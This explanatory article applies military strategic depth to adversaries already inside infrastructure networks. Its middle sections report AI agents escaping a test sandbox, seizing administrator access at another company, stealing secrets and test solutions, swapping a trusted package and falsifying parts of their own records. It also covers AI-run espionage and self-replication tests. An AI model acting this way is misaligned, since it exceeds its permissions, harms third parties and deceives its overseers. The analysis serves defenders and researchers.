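# Strategic depth against an AI adversary already inside a country's networks and supply chains

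## What is strategic depth, and how does it buy time?

Strategic depth is the space, reserves and productive capacity a defender can lose or give up and still gain time to recover. In older military usage, it means the distance between a country's front line and the places it cannot do without, such as its capital, big cities and arms factories. A country with plenty of depth can lose battles near the border, fall back, and still have an army and an industry behind the line. In *Gathering Clouds*, Herzinger (2026), a Microsoft policy lead, describes the older idea as trading space for time and proposes that states now measure their depth in data and computing power.

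Strategic depth is how far an attacker must go to reach something the defender must not lose. This differs from the distance between two countries. Washington and Mexico City are about 3,000 km apart, yet the United States and Mexico share a long border, as Pickering (2012) points out in *Proximity, maps and conflict*. Two neighbors can have different depths if one's capital is near their shared border and the other's is far behind it.

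### How distance slows an invader

Part of the delay is travel time. An army that advances 20 km a day needs 50 days to cover 1,000 km, even if it meets no resistance.

Supply also slows the attacker as the front moves farther from its depot. Suppose a lorry can drive 200 km a day. With the front 100 km from the depot, it makes one round trip daily. At 500 km, the round trip takes five days, so the same fleet delivers a fifth as much and uses more fuel per load. The attacker can buy more lorries, repair railways or slow its advance, but each of these takes time.

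A longer road is also easier to attack. Troops guarding bridges and convoys can't fight at the front, and an army that advances too far may have its retreat cut off. The defender also usually knows the ground better. In *Risk Distance*, Demarest, Welch and Bartles (2016) give the example of a chase uphill through mountains. Wherever two streams meet, the fugitive knows which one he means to follow, but the pursuer often has to guess.

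Distance also gives warning. An army has to gather tanks, fuel and bridging equipment before it crosses a border, and observers can see it doing so. Once the invasion starts, a city far from the frontier may have weeks of notice.

In military terms, an attack's culminating point is the point beyond which it becomes imprudent. Demarest and colleagues call the distance to that point "risk distance" and want planners to calculate it habitually. It usually shrinks as "cost distance" grows, meaning the time, money and other resources needed to move people and goods. Extreme heat, for example, forces a unit to carry more water, which shortens its safe operating range. They also report an office conversation in which an American soldier's lunch at a remote post in Afghanistan was said to cost around $130, with $20 of that rumoured to reach the Taliban along the supply road. Neither figure has a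 written source, but the story illustrates how a long supply line can end up funding the enemy.

Delay only postpones defeat unless the defender uses the time it gains. It can call up reservists, prepare new lines further back, move factories and ministries out of reach, bring in allies and study how the attacker fights.

The Soviet Union in 1941 is the standard example. Germany attacked in June, and by December the Soviet army had retreated from occupied Poland to the outskirts of Moscow. The retreat gave up land and the people who lived on it, but it gave the government time to move much of its industry east of the Ural Mountains. The relocated factories later supplied the Soviet counterattack. Meanwhile, the German army's supply line grew longer as it advanced. In Herzinger's summary, distance, scale and overstretched logistics hurt the attacker more than its battlefield victories helped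 it.

Countries without such room need other ways to gain time. Israel, about 14 km across at its narrowest within its internationally recognised borders, relies on deterrence, superior firepower and a readiness to strike first. During the Cold War, China instead built depth in peacetime by placing critical infrastructure and defence plants far inland.

### Boulding's loss-of-strength gradient

The economist Kenneth Boulding presented a simple model of the effect of distance in *Conflict and Defense* (1962). He called it the loss-of-strength gradient and, as Pickering recounts, summed it up as "the further, the weaker". In the model, a state is strongest at its home base, and its strength falls at a constant rate with distance. Anderton and Carter (2012) explain in *Geography and Technology of Conflict* that the home base might be a state's capital or a rebel group's mountain hideout.

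In algebra, an attacker with home strength *a*, which loses *c* units of strength per unit of distance *s*, arrives with

*a* − *cs*

and a defender of strength *b* holds if

*b* > *a* − *cs*.

Suppose an attacker starts with a strength of 100 and loses 0.05 for each kilometre it advances. After 1,000 km it has 50 left, so the weaker country, with a strength of 60, holds. The table keeps the two home strengths fixed and varies the rest.

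| Loss per km (*c*) | Distance (*s*) | Attacker's strength on arrival | Defender of strength 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1,000 km | 50 | holds |
| 0.05 | 800 km | 60 | evenly matched |
| 0.05 | 300 km | 85 | falls |
| 0.02 | 1,000 km | 80 | falls |
| 0 | 1,000 km | 100 | falls |
| 0 | 10,000 km | 100 | falls |

At the original loss rate, the defender must be more than 800 km from the attacker's base. At 1,000 km, the defender needs the loss rate to be above 0.04. When the loss rate, *c*, reaches zero, distance doesn't help, and the side with more strength at home wins everywhere.

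With the same numbers, if the defender also loses 0.05 for each kilometre it moves from its own base, the two sides are equal 900 km from the attacker's base, where each has 55. The attacker can overrun everything up to that line and still fail to take the last 100 km. If the defender keeps its essential industry there, it can give up most of the space and still have the capacity to recover.

An attacker can reduce the effect of the gradient by starting closer. From a forward base 300 km away, a force of 100 arrives with 85. To arrive with 85 from the original 1,000 km, the attacker would need a home strength of 135. According to Demarest and colleagues, Boulding concluded that it made more sense for the United States to station forces in Europe during the Cold War than to add to its total force.

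Pickering tested ten measures of distance against data on 553,274 yearly pairings of states from 1946 to 2001, 294 of which were at war, and concluded that distance remains an important variable. That result concerns which states fight each other, and does not show that distance lets the weaker side hold out. Scholars have also not settled how to use the gradient. *Power, Parity, and Place* (2025), an article in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, criticizes comparisons of national power that leave it out.

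Strength is harder to measure than the algebra makes it look. Boulding admitted this in 1962, and Pickering notes that by 1989 he considered a usable measure of power "virtually impossible". The 100 and the 60 are therefore illustrative figures that nobody could look up for two real countries. Boulding also came to think that cheaper transport and longer-range missiles were flattening the gradient. At least one later critic replied that any flattening was temporary, because transport does not stay easy and air power cannot replace troops on the ground.

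In *War Without Pain, and Other Models* (1963), a review of Boulding's book, the strategist Thomas Schelling raised a different problem, which is that Boulding's model contains no uncertainty. He contrasted it with the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz's warning that an overextended offensive, once it runs out of momentum in enemy territory, ends in a reversal rather than at a stable frontier where the two sides' strengths balance. A defender relying on strategic depth is waiting for that reversal. Boulding's formula gives the strengths at the moment of contact, but it has no term for how long the attacker took to get there or what the defender built in the meantime.

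### An adversary that is already inside

An embedded adversary is an opponent that has access to the defender's systems or supplies before open conflict begins. It might be a state's hackers, a state that uses an AI system, or an AI system that acts without any state's orders. Prepositioning means gaining and keeping access to a system in peacetime to disrupt it later. Governments now report finding such access in working infrastructure.

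In Boulding's terms, prepositioning resembles a forward base on the defender's own territory. A command sent through a network also loses almost no strength on the way, so *c* is close to zero for the command itself. The attacker can therefore bring its full strength of 100 against the defender's 60, however far apart their capitals are.

In an attack over a network, however, *a* is the attacker's ability to do damage through the access it holds, which could be far below its military strength, and *b* is how well the defender protects the machines under attack. Setting *c* to zero removes the protection of distance, but it does not prove that the attacker wins.

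At an electricity company, staff read email and send bills on office computers, which form a network because they exchange data. The company also has operational technology (OT), the computers that run physical processes. Its OT opens and closes breakers, while OT elsewhere drives pumps and production lines. An intruder who reads the billing files steals information, but one who controls the OT can cut off a town's power.

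The company may keep its customer records in the cloud, meaning on computers it rents from a provider over the network. Providers group their data centres by area into cloud regions and run each region as a unit.

The company can put different kinds of barriers between the office and the breakers. An air gap is the absence of any physical or wireless data connection between a system and outside networks. Logical isolation is separation enforced by software settings on equipment that remains connected. The two can look alike on a diagram, but an attacker who takes over the settings can undo logical isolation remotely, while crossing an air gap takes a person, a device or an unplanned signal that bridges it.

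If the company cuts its links to outside networks and keeps its essential service running, it has achieved disconnected operation. Ten such companies spread across ten provinces still face common-mode failure if they all use the same control software or trust the same administrator's password. In a common-mode failure, one cause disables many sites at once because they share software, credentials or suppliers.

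Physical geography still matters to networks, because a data centre has a location and somebody has to go there to replace a burnt-out part. Zager and Zager, in *George Washington's Teachings On Cyberwar*, apply military geography to networks, starting from the layers that American military doctrine distinguishes. The physical layer is hardware and cables. The logical layer covers arrangements such as a website that is hosted in several places but reached at one address, and the persona layer holds the accounts that represent users. They propose adding a layer for the people and programmed devices that make decisions, including industrial controllers. An intruder with a valid administrator's account works in the persona layer, where distance from the data centre may make no difference.

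### Two tests for depth without distance

Distance held off an invader while the defender reacted, and it also preserved a productive rear area that could last until recovery. Against an embedded adversary, a defender has to secure the time to react and the productive capacity separately. The two tests below, devised for this reference, are a way to judge whether it has done so.

The first concerns speed. Detection, decision and disconnection must together take less time than the adversary needs to do decisive harm:

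detection time + decision time + disconnection time < time to decisive harm.

The clock starts when the adversary begins the action that leads to the harm, which may be years after it first got in. Suppose a utility needs six hours to notice the action, ten to agree on a response and two to disconnect. Its total of 18 hours is fast enough against an adversary that needs 24 hours to do the harm, but not against one that needs 15. If the utility had already found the intruder, it would need no time for detection, and its total of 12 hours would be fast enough against both. Disconnection here means that the adversary can no longer do the harm, so unplugging a cable is not enough if hostile code on the machines can carry on without further orders.

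Detecting the cause of a failure can be slow even when the failure is obvious. Zager and Zager describe an incident in San Diego in 2007, when air traffic control, emergency pagers, cash machines and harbour traffic management all malfunctioned for about two hours. Investigators took three days to trace the failures to a single cause, a US Navy exercise that had jammed the satellite timing signal. An operator in such an incident sees at once that something is wrong, but cannot tell which link to cut before the damage is over. AI could shift either side of the inequality, by speeding up the attack or helping the defender spot it.

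The second test concerns staying power. Endurance must exceed rebuild time:

endurance > rebuild time.

Endurance is how long a disconnected service or region can run before an essential input runs out. The first input to run out sets the limit, so a hospital with three weeks of fuel and four days of oxygen has an endurance of four days. Rebuild time is how long it takes to restore compromised systems from sources known to be clean. If the same hospital needs ten days to rebuild, it will run out of oxygen six days before its systems are restored, however quickly it disconnected.

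Ordinary accidents show how far apart these quantities can be. When a windstorm cut power across the eastern United States in June 2012, mobile phone sites switched to batteries that ran out within hours. Zager and Zager report that seventeen emergency call centres in three states went down completely, affecting more than two million people. After an earthquake damaged nine undersea cables near Taiwan in December 2006, eleven ships needed 49 days to restore normal service. The repair crews did not have to search for hostile code or wonder whether their spare parts were safe. Common-mode failure would lengthen the wait further, because every damaged site would need the same specialists and the same clean copies of the software at once.

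A defender has to pass both tests, and doing well on one can make the other harder. An operator that cuts its links at the first doubtful signal gains hours on the first test, but it immediately starts using up its reserves, perhaps for a false alarm.

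## How far inside are adversaries already, and could an AI be one of them?

How readily an operator should cut its links depends partly on how likely it is that an adversary is already inside, which varies with the kind of adversary. A state may use AI tools to break in faster or with fewer people. AI agents, programs that plan and act with little supervision, may go beyond their developer's instructions. An AI system might one day keep itself running on computers that nobody assigned to it and pursue its own goals.

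These cases differ in who can end the intrusion. A government can call off its hackers, and other governments can threaten it or bargain with it. A developer can shut down its own agents once it knows what they are doing. None of this would work on a self-sustaining AI, so defenders would have to clean every machine it occupied. That kind of AI is still a hypothesis, but the other two cases have happened. US agencies have documented that one state kept its access for years, and OpenAI's agents spent about two and a half days inside another company's systems in July 2026.

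### A state with years of access

Volt Typhoon is a group of hackers who, according to Western governments and companies, work for the Chinese state. *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*, by the American agencies CISA, the NSA and the FBI (2024), reported that the group had broken into the office networks of multiple infrastructure operators, mostly in communications, energy, transport, and water and wastewater. Some victims were on the US mainland and others in US territories, including Guam, a Pacific island with large American bases. The hackers had kept their access to some victims' networks for at least five years.

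The agencies judged with high confidence that the group was prepositioning. They believed it held office networks so that it could later move into operational technology (OT) and disrupt it during a major crisis or a war with the United States. They based this on the group's targets and behaviour, which did not fit ordinary spying. At one water utility, the hackers spent nine months working their way to a server next to the OT. That server held saved login profiles for water treatment plants, wells and an electrical substation.

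That is strong evidence that the group had access, but weaker evidence of what it could do with it. The five-year figure applies to only some of the victims, and reaching a server next to the pumps is a step short of controlling them. The agencies are also inferring the group's purpose, since it has not carried out the disruption they fear and China denies involvement. But the agencies could count only the intrusions they had found, and even where the five-year figure applies, it is a minimum.

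In Boulding's terms, Volt Typhoon had built its forward base before any war began. The agencies don't mention any use of AI. They describe people who logged in with valid accounts and used the administration tools already on the machines, which made them hard to tell from the utility's own staff.

The clearest account of a state using AI to break into networks is *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025), published in November 2025. It reports that a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's Claude model against about thirty targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic estimates that the model did 80 to 90 percent of the work, with people stepping in at a few decision points. A small number of the attempts succeeded. Claude's output also exaggerated what it had found and sometimes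 included passwords that did not work.

If staff time limits how many operations a hacking group can run, handing 80 to 90 percent of the work to a model would let the same people run five to ten times as many. However, the figures come from Anthropic, whose product the hackers used, and the campaign was for espionage. It shows a state using AI to break into networks, but not to hold infrastructure for later sabotage.

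### Agents that went beyond their instructions

The best-documented case of AI agents breaking into a real company's systems without orders began as a test. OpenAI was running its models on ExploitGym, an exercise that measures how well models find and exploit software flaws. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents worked in a sandbox, an environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet. But the sandbox was only logically isolated. It was still connected to an internal service that supplied software packages, and the agents got out through that service.

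They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for download. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) count roughly 1,200 agents that found one another on an unauthorised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. The three investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for six days on behalf of METR, an organisation that tests AI models.

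The table gives the sequence in UTC. Most of the times come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident. Three come from noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, which summarises *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), a reconstruction by the victim, Hugging Face.

| Date and time | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the public internet from OpenAI's test environment |
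| 9 July, 02:28 | First action in Hugging Face's reconstruction |
| 11 July, 04:38 | A Hugging Face production machine gives up internal data |
| 11 July, 16:07 | Agents run their first command on a Hugging Face machine |
| 11 July, 22:43 | One stolen credential gives them administrator rights over several clusters of machines |
| 13 July, 14:14 | Last recorded action, after Hugging Face cut network access |
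| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing whose agents carried it out |
| 19 July, 12:03 | An alert at OpenAI flags unusual activity on its own systems |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI begins to stop the test runs |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the Hugging Face intrusion |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part publicly |
| 29 July | OpenAI shuts down the last related version of the main model |

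#### How long detection took

Hugging Face's delay has to be worked out from two statements. In Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, the company wrote that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week". The last action came at 14:14 on Monday 13 July, when the security team had already cut access. If the week began on Monday, detection fell somewhere between midnight and 14:14 that day. Counting from the first loss of internal data at 04:38 on 11 July:

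- earliest: 13 July, 00:00 − 11 July, 04:38 = 43 hours 22 minutes
- latest: 13 July, 14:14 − 11 July, 04:38 = 57 hours 36 minutes

The victim therefore needed roughly two days, most of them a weekend.

OpenAI, the developer, took far longer. Its alert came 8 days and 7 hours after that first loss of data, nearly 6 days after the agents' last action at Hugging Face, and 11 and a half days after the agents returned to the internet on 8 July. Even then, the alert concerned only OpenAI's own systems.

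OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer worried about its own data. It learned of its connection to the intrusion on 20 July, about nine days after the intrusion began, when it found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored elsewhere and asked Hugging Face to change them. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that Hugging Face had already changed two of them because an attacker had taken them.

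Part of the delay came after staff had already seen signs of the problem. OpenAI reports that one of its internal teams saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet around 26 May. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July, after the agents had knocked out the package service by overloading it, responders found that they had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, rebuilt it and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, but the agents were back on the internet just after midnight.

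By the first test, detection on 27 June was quick enough but the decision was wrong. The intrusion at Hugging Face came fourteen days after that decision. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

Hugging Face had a similar problem over a shorter period. noze reports that several of the company's security tools produced signals during the attack, but staff did not prioritize them highly enough or connect them in time. The company has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

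#### What the agents could have done

Judging by the timings alone, Hugging Face lost the race that the first test describes. The agents needed about 18 hours to get from the first internal data to administrator rights over several clusters. Detection took at least 43 hours, not counting the time needed to decide on a response and cut links. If administrator control counts as decisive harm, the company was more than a day too late.

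The agents did little damage with that control, though a saboteur with the same access would have had no reason to hold back. They ran code on 41 production machines, downloaded four private code repositories and reached private data, including solutions to the tests they were taking. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models and datasets that its users download, and none of the agents' changes to its code reached a release. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) quotes a Hugging Face engineer who noticed that the agents ran every destructive cloud command in simulation mode.

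AI agents at OpenAI created a supply-chain risk when they replaced a trusted package in the company's internal store with their own software. Any machine that later requested the package could have received the agents' version, though OpenAI found no evidence that any did. If the store had served many organisations, the same swap could have caused a common-mode failure, in which one fault affects many of them at once.

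Shutting the agents out also took longer than noticing them. Five hours and 34 minutes passed between OpenAI's alert and the first attempt to stop the runs. Meanwhile, agents read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, from a store in the company's cloud and took full control of one of the machines running their test environment. Three minutes before responders began stopping the runs, an agent also solved one of the exercises OpenAI had actually set. Responders then removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had made and disabled 311 repositories the agents had used for messages. OpenAI stopped all work with the main model on 25 July but found another version still running on 29 July, ten days after the alert.

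Hugging Face moved faster once it knew about the intrusion. By 16 July, three days after it cut the agents off, it had rebuilt the compromised machines, though it was still replacing passwords and keys more widely. Its staff first tried to analyse the attack logs with commercial AI models, but the models' safety rules blocked much of the work. Any defender who relies on outside services could face the same problem. The team switched to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines.

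#### How far to trust the account

Most of this sequence comes from the two companies' own logs. Wijk and colleagues independently examined about 1,300 agent transcripts, but OpenAI chose the period they covered, which ended on 13 July, and their remit excluded OpenAI's response. They also had to rely for much of the reading on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. As a result, no outsider has confirmed OpenAI's part of the detection delay in the same detail.

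Two unnamed people had earlier given Reuters a similar account, which The Straits Times carried as *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*. They said that OpenAI realised its agent was responsible only after Hugging Face went public on 16 July, and that staff spotted clues in the logs over the weekend of 18 and 19 July. OpenAI replied that the report contained inaccuracies but did not say which. The accounts also differ slightly on the events of 9 July, when the agents took over a program that a customer of a third company, Modal, had left exposed, and used it as a base. By noze's summary, they had full control there at 04:01, while OpenAI puts its first confirmed sign of such control at 11:34. This difference of a few hours barely affects the delay of more than a week.

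The motive is more open to dispute. According to a summary reproduced in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), Hugging Face believed the agents were trying to cheat by stealing the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Many had received impossible tasks, because the flaw they had to exploit could not do what the exercise required. They had already worked out the answers the scorer would accept, but expected it to check how they had got them.

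Under both explanations, the agents count as systems that exceed their instructions. Some of them recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task and took part anyway. They also looked for ways to falsify their own records, and managed to falsify small parts of them in about 7 percent of the transcripts that investigators checked. Neither explanation requires that the agents wanted to survive or to keep Hugging Face's machines. METR has since asked for investigations that go further, and The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists among the open questions whether an agent would have done something more severe in other circumstances.

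The agents attacked Hugging Face because they thought it held something useful for their task, which offers defenders only limited comfort. Agents with a different task could find a water company's network useful in the same way, and its operator would have no prior dispute with anyone to take as a warning.

### Could an AI keep itself going?

A language model consists of its weights, the very large file of numbers that training produces, and it runs only where someone has loaded that file onto suitable hardware. Besides getting into a network, a self-sustaining AI would have to copy its weights out, find hardware it could pay for or steal, and keep running there without the owner noticing.

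In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) told two freely available models, one from Meta and one from Alibaba, to copy themselves. Meta's model produced a separate working copy in 50 percent of trials, and Alibaba's did in 90 percent. The models could already reach their own files and nobody was trying to stop them, so the experiment is little evidence of whether they could get past an owner or a cloud provider.

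*RepliBench* (Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests from the UK's AI Security Institute, divides self-replication into obtaining resources, stealing model weights, copying onto new hardware and persisting there. The best of five models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of 20 groups of tasks, and on 9 of 20 for the hardest versions. The models could rent cloud machines and steal weights from behind simple protections, but they struggled with identity checks and with setting up copies that would keep running reliably. The researchers concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication.

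Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, seventeen months before the Hugging Face intrusion, so its failures in those tests are a poor guide to what a current model cannot do. The tests also measured each step separately. If a system succeeds at each of four independent steps half the time, it will complete all four in a row only about 6 percent of the time. But it could try again after failing, and an attacker needs to succeed only once.

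The July incident gives some newer evidence, although it was not a test of self-replication. The agents obtained outside credentials and took over machines, and noze reports that they built a self-restarting fleet of control programs across eleven Hugging Face machines. They also recovered from eviction. They were back on the internet less than two days after OpenAI rebuilt its package service, and they had a new message board 16 hours later. On 19 July, agents running a different unreleased model regained administrator access with key material that earlier agents had left in readable storage, so no single agent had to survive for later ones to get back in.

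The agents nevertheless depended on OpenAI throughout. OpenAI's list of key events includes no theft of model weights. The models ran on OpenAI's hardware and at its expense, and the control programs on Hugging Face's machines waited for instructions from agents running elsewhere. Wijk and colleagues found that activity fell away once many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, for reasons they could not establish. OpenAI was slow to stop the remaining runs, taking another week, but it could do so alone.

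In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, forecast an internet-wide botnet. A botnet is a large number of hijacked computers that obey one controller. Criminals have run botnets for decades, but an AI would control this one.

Hardware is the most serious reason for doubt. A model with a trillion weights, stored at half a byte each, fills 500 gigabytes, and needs that much fast memory to run at a useful speed. The home routers and cameras that make up many botnets have far less. They could relay traffic for such a model or attack other machines on its instructions, but the model itself would have to run at sites with specialised chips. Those sites are few, expensive and closely metered, and a defender who shut them down would leave the hijacked devices without a controller.

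Paying for computing is a related difficulty. Wijk and colleagues estimate that they used about $400,000 in credits for OpenAI's models during their investigation. A system that paid for its own computing would need a steady income on roughly that scale, or it would have to steal computing time and hope that whoever was billed did not notice.

Both arguments weaken as capable models become smaller and easier to obtain. Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2 on its own hardware within days of the attack, and an intruder with a stolen cloud account could do the same. The weights are free to download, so it would not need to smuggle any out of a laboratory. A few dozen hidden copies might be enough to direct a very large botnet, and finding them among the world's data centres is harder than switching off a single test at OpenAI.

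The evidence is thinnest on whether an AI can stay unnoticed. The July agents made about 17,600 recorded actions in four and a half days, roughly 163 an hour, and most of them failed. They crashed a service they depended on and set off alerts at both companies. This may reflect their goal more than their ability, since a test with a time limit rewards speed, not patience. Volt Typhoon's people were patient and quiet, and their longest known stay was more than 700 times as long as the agents' time inside Hugging Face. It is not known whether an AI could stay quiet for that long without human direction.

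One of the METR investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the July incident a major warning shot and said it might be the last. But nobody has yet shown an AI system holding access across a country's infrastructure for months, undetected and without anyone else paying for the computers it runs on.

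## What still slows an adversary that is already inside?

An invading army has to travel, bring up supplies and guard a long route through unfamiliar territory, and it gives warning when it gathers at the border. An embedded adversary does not have to travel, because a command from another continent reaches a circuit breaker in less than a second.

Distance does not strain an AI adversary's supplies either. Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, point out that a robot weapon stops when it runs out of fuel, ammunition or spare parts, but a software agent needs none of these to copy itself and attack. An AI system still needs chips and electricity, but no more for a distant target than for a near one, so the loss rate in Boulding's formula stays close to zero.

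The defender also loses most of its warning. OODA Loop's *State Sponsored Cyber Threats*, a commentary on access planted for a future war, describes an intruder that steals nothing, spreads no further than necessary and may send no signal home for years. An intruder this quiet can't be sure its access still works. If it checks just before using that access, an alert defender may notice, but would probably get only hours or days of warning, while a massing army might give weeks.

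Of the things that slow an invading army, the dangers it meets along the way still apply best to an adversary that is already inside. The intruder has to stay hidden on machines that other people run, and it has to learn how a plant works before it can do much harm there, which can take longer than an army's march to the capital.

### The subversive trilemma

*The Subversive Trilemma* (Maschmeyer, 2021) argues that this hidden work explains why cyber operations have achieved less than many strategists expected. It treats hacking as subversion, in which an attacker secretly exploits flaws in a system and turns it against its owner. Subversion takes few resources because the attacker uses the victim's own systems, but it depends on secrecy. Unlike an army, which can fight on after the enemy has seen it, an intruder who is found can lose access, because the victim can delete the hostile code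 and close the flaw.

Maschmeyer judges an operation by its speed, intensity and control. Speed depends on how long the operation takes, from the start of preparations to the effect. Intensity depends on how badly it hurts each target and how many targets it reaches. Control is the attacker's command over the system it has entered and over what happens as a result.

A gain in speed, impact or precision tends to reduce the other two, and no attacker can maximise all three. Hackers who move quickly have less time to study the target and make more mistakes. If they go after more machines, or more sensitive ones, more people have a chance to notice. If they want a precise effect, they have to prepare for longer and usually settle for fewer targets. Stuxnet, the carefully calibrated malware that sabotaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, took five years to develop.

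Maschmeyer tested the idea on five operations against Ukraine. He attributes four to Sandworm, a hacking group linked to Russian military intelligence, and thinks the same agency probably sponsored the fifth, the attack on the election commission.

| Operation | Preparation | Effect | What limited it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election commission, May 2014 | 2 to 3 months | Put computers out of action for up to 20 hours | Staff restored them from backups before the vote |
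| Power grid, December 2015 | 19 months | Cut off 230,000 people | Staff restored power by hand within 6 hours |
| Power grid, December 2016 | 31 months | Cut 202.9 megawatts near Kyiv | Staff restored power by hand in 75 minutes |
| NotPetya, June 2017 | 6 months | Disabled about 500,000 computers in Ukraine | It spread to 65 countries, including Russia |
| BadRabbit, October 2017 | 12 months | Hit about 200 targets | The hackers held back its spread |

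### Two attacks on Ukraine's power grid

The 2015 attack began on 12 May 2014 with emails to staff at Ukrainian power companies. Somebody opened the attachment, which offered general information about the country's railways. The hackers took about five months to reach the software that operators use to watch and control the grid. They spent another fourteen months learning how to use it.

On the afternoon of 23 December 2015, the attackers entered commands that disconnected about thirty substations. They also swamped the companies' telephone support lines, and ninety minutes later they began deleting the data on the affected computers. Staff switched to manual control and restored power within six hours, before the wiped computers had been repaired. The lost supply was about 0.015 percent of Ukraine's daily electricity consumption.

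A year later, Sandworm attacked a substation near Kyiv with more ambitious malware, which could in theory have caused lasting damage by disabling the relays that protect the equipment. The malware cut the power at 23:53 on 17 December 2016. But the hackers had missed that the control system reversed network addresses when it carried out commands, so they had entered the wrong ones. The attack caused no lasting damage, and staff restored full power by hand in an hour and a quarter.

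Maschmeyer sees the two attacks as support for the trilemma, since Sandworm aimed for a more intense effect in 2016, took longer and still lost control. His figures only partly support this. He counts both attacks from the same emails of May 2014, so the 31 months for the second include only twelve after the first blackout. He also rates the 2016 outage as milder, but by his own conversion the 202.9 megawatts lost would supply around 600,000 Ukrainian households. The 2016 attack may therefore have cut power to more homes than the 2015 attack, though for about a fifth as long and while most people were asleep.

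The better evidence is how the attacks failed. In 2014 the hackers overlooked the election commission's backups. In 2015 they could not stop staff from working the switches by hand. In 2016 they misunderstood how the equipment read an address, which shows that an intruder with valid passwords can still be unfamiliar with the plant.

The defenders nearly wasted this advantage. Every company that lost power in 2015 had discovered the intrusion months earlier, and so passed the detection stage of the first test, but none had acted on it.

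### An attacker who doesn't need control

NotPetya came closest to escaping the trilemma. Sandworm broke into the company behind M.E.Doc, an accounting program popular in Ukraine, and hid malware in its software updates. The malware spread by itself and irreversibly destroyed data, causing common-mode failure on a national scale after only six months of preparation. Maschmeyer puts the cost at about 0.5 percent of Ukraine's gross domestic product for 2017.

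The hackers gave up control to achieve this. NotPetya spread to Rosneft, Russia's state oil company, and the United States imposed sanctions on Russia. Ukraine also kept its pro-European course, which is why Maschmeyer still considers the operation a poor trade-off for Russia.

However, loss of control only restrains an attacker who cares about the consequences. A government already at war may accept damage in neutral countries, and even some at home. An AI system pursuing its own goal might not care about either. Such an adversary needs only speed and intensity, and the trilemma allows both.

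Five operations against a single country are also a narrow base for a general theory, and Maschmeyer acknowledges that none of them tested his prediction about speed on its own. Healey (2022), in *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer’s “Subversion Trilemma”*, objected that Maschmeyer's conclusion that cyber operations are of limited use ignores several key factors. Maschmeyer (2022), in *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond*, replied that cyber operations tend to become less effective as the attacker's goals become more important and urgent.

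Prepositioning weakens that reply's point about urgency. Hackers who have spent their nineteen months preparing in peacetime can act within minutes of a war breaking out. Preparation still delays them, but the delay falls in the years when the defender is least alert, and little of it may remain once the crisis starts.

But the attacker has to keep its access alive. The longer it stays, the more likely it is that an engineer will replace the server it uses or install an update that shuts it out. A few days before the NotPetya attack, M.E.Doc sent its customers an update without the hackers' backdoor, which a researcher at the security company ESET thinks took the hackers by surprise. Maschmeyer concedes that nuclear-armed rivals who expect to fight each other eventually, such as the United States and China, might find the gains worth the effort and risk. Volt Typhoon's years inside American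 utilities fit his example.

### Does AI relax the trade-off?

In 2021 Maschmeyer expected AI to help both sides. It could give attackers more control over large operations by mapping networks and coordinating malware, but it could also help defenders find them. He concluded that the trilemma would probably remain.

Since then, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested how well AI models attack simulated networks, known as cyber ranges. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 machines. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, reported that this Anthropic model was the first to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average.

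The same model failed on Cooling Tower, a range built around operational technology (OT). It got stuck in the office-computer sections, so the result showed little about its skill with industrial equipment. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported in May that, within weeks, a newer version had finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10.

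AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, estimates that the leading models anyone can download are four to seven months behind the frontier. The best of them, GLM-5.2, got about as far on The Last Ones, at an estimated $46 a run, as a leading closed model released less than seven months earlier. Access to the newest closed model therefore gives an attacker only a short lead.

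#### A test range is easier than a defended plant

AISI gives the model a foothold in the network before the test begins, and its experts plant weaknesses that form a route to the end. Nobody monitors the network, the usual security tools are missing, and the test does not penalize the model for actions that would set off an alarm.

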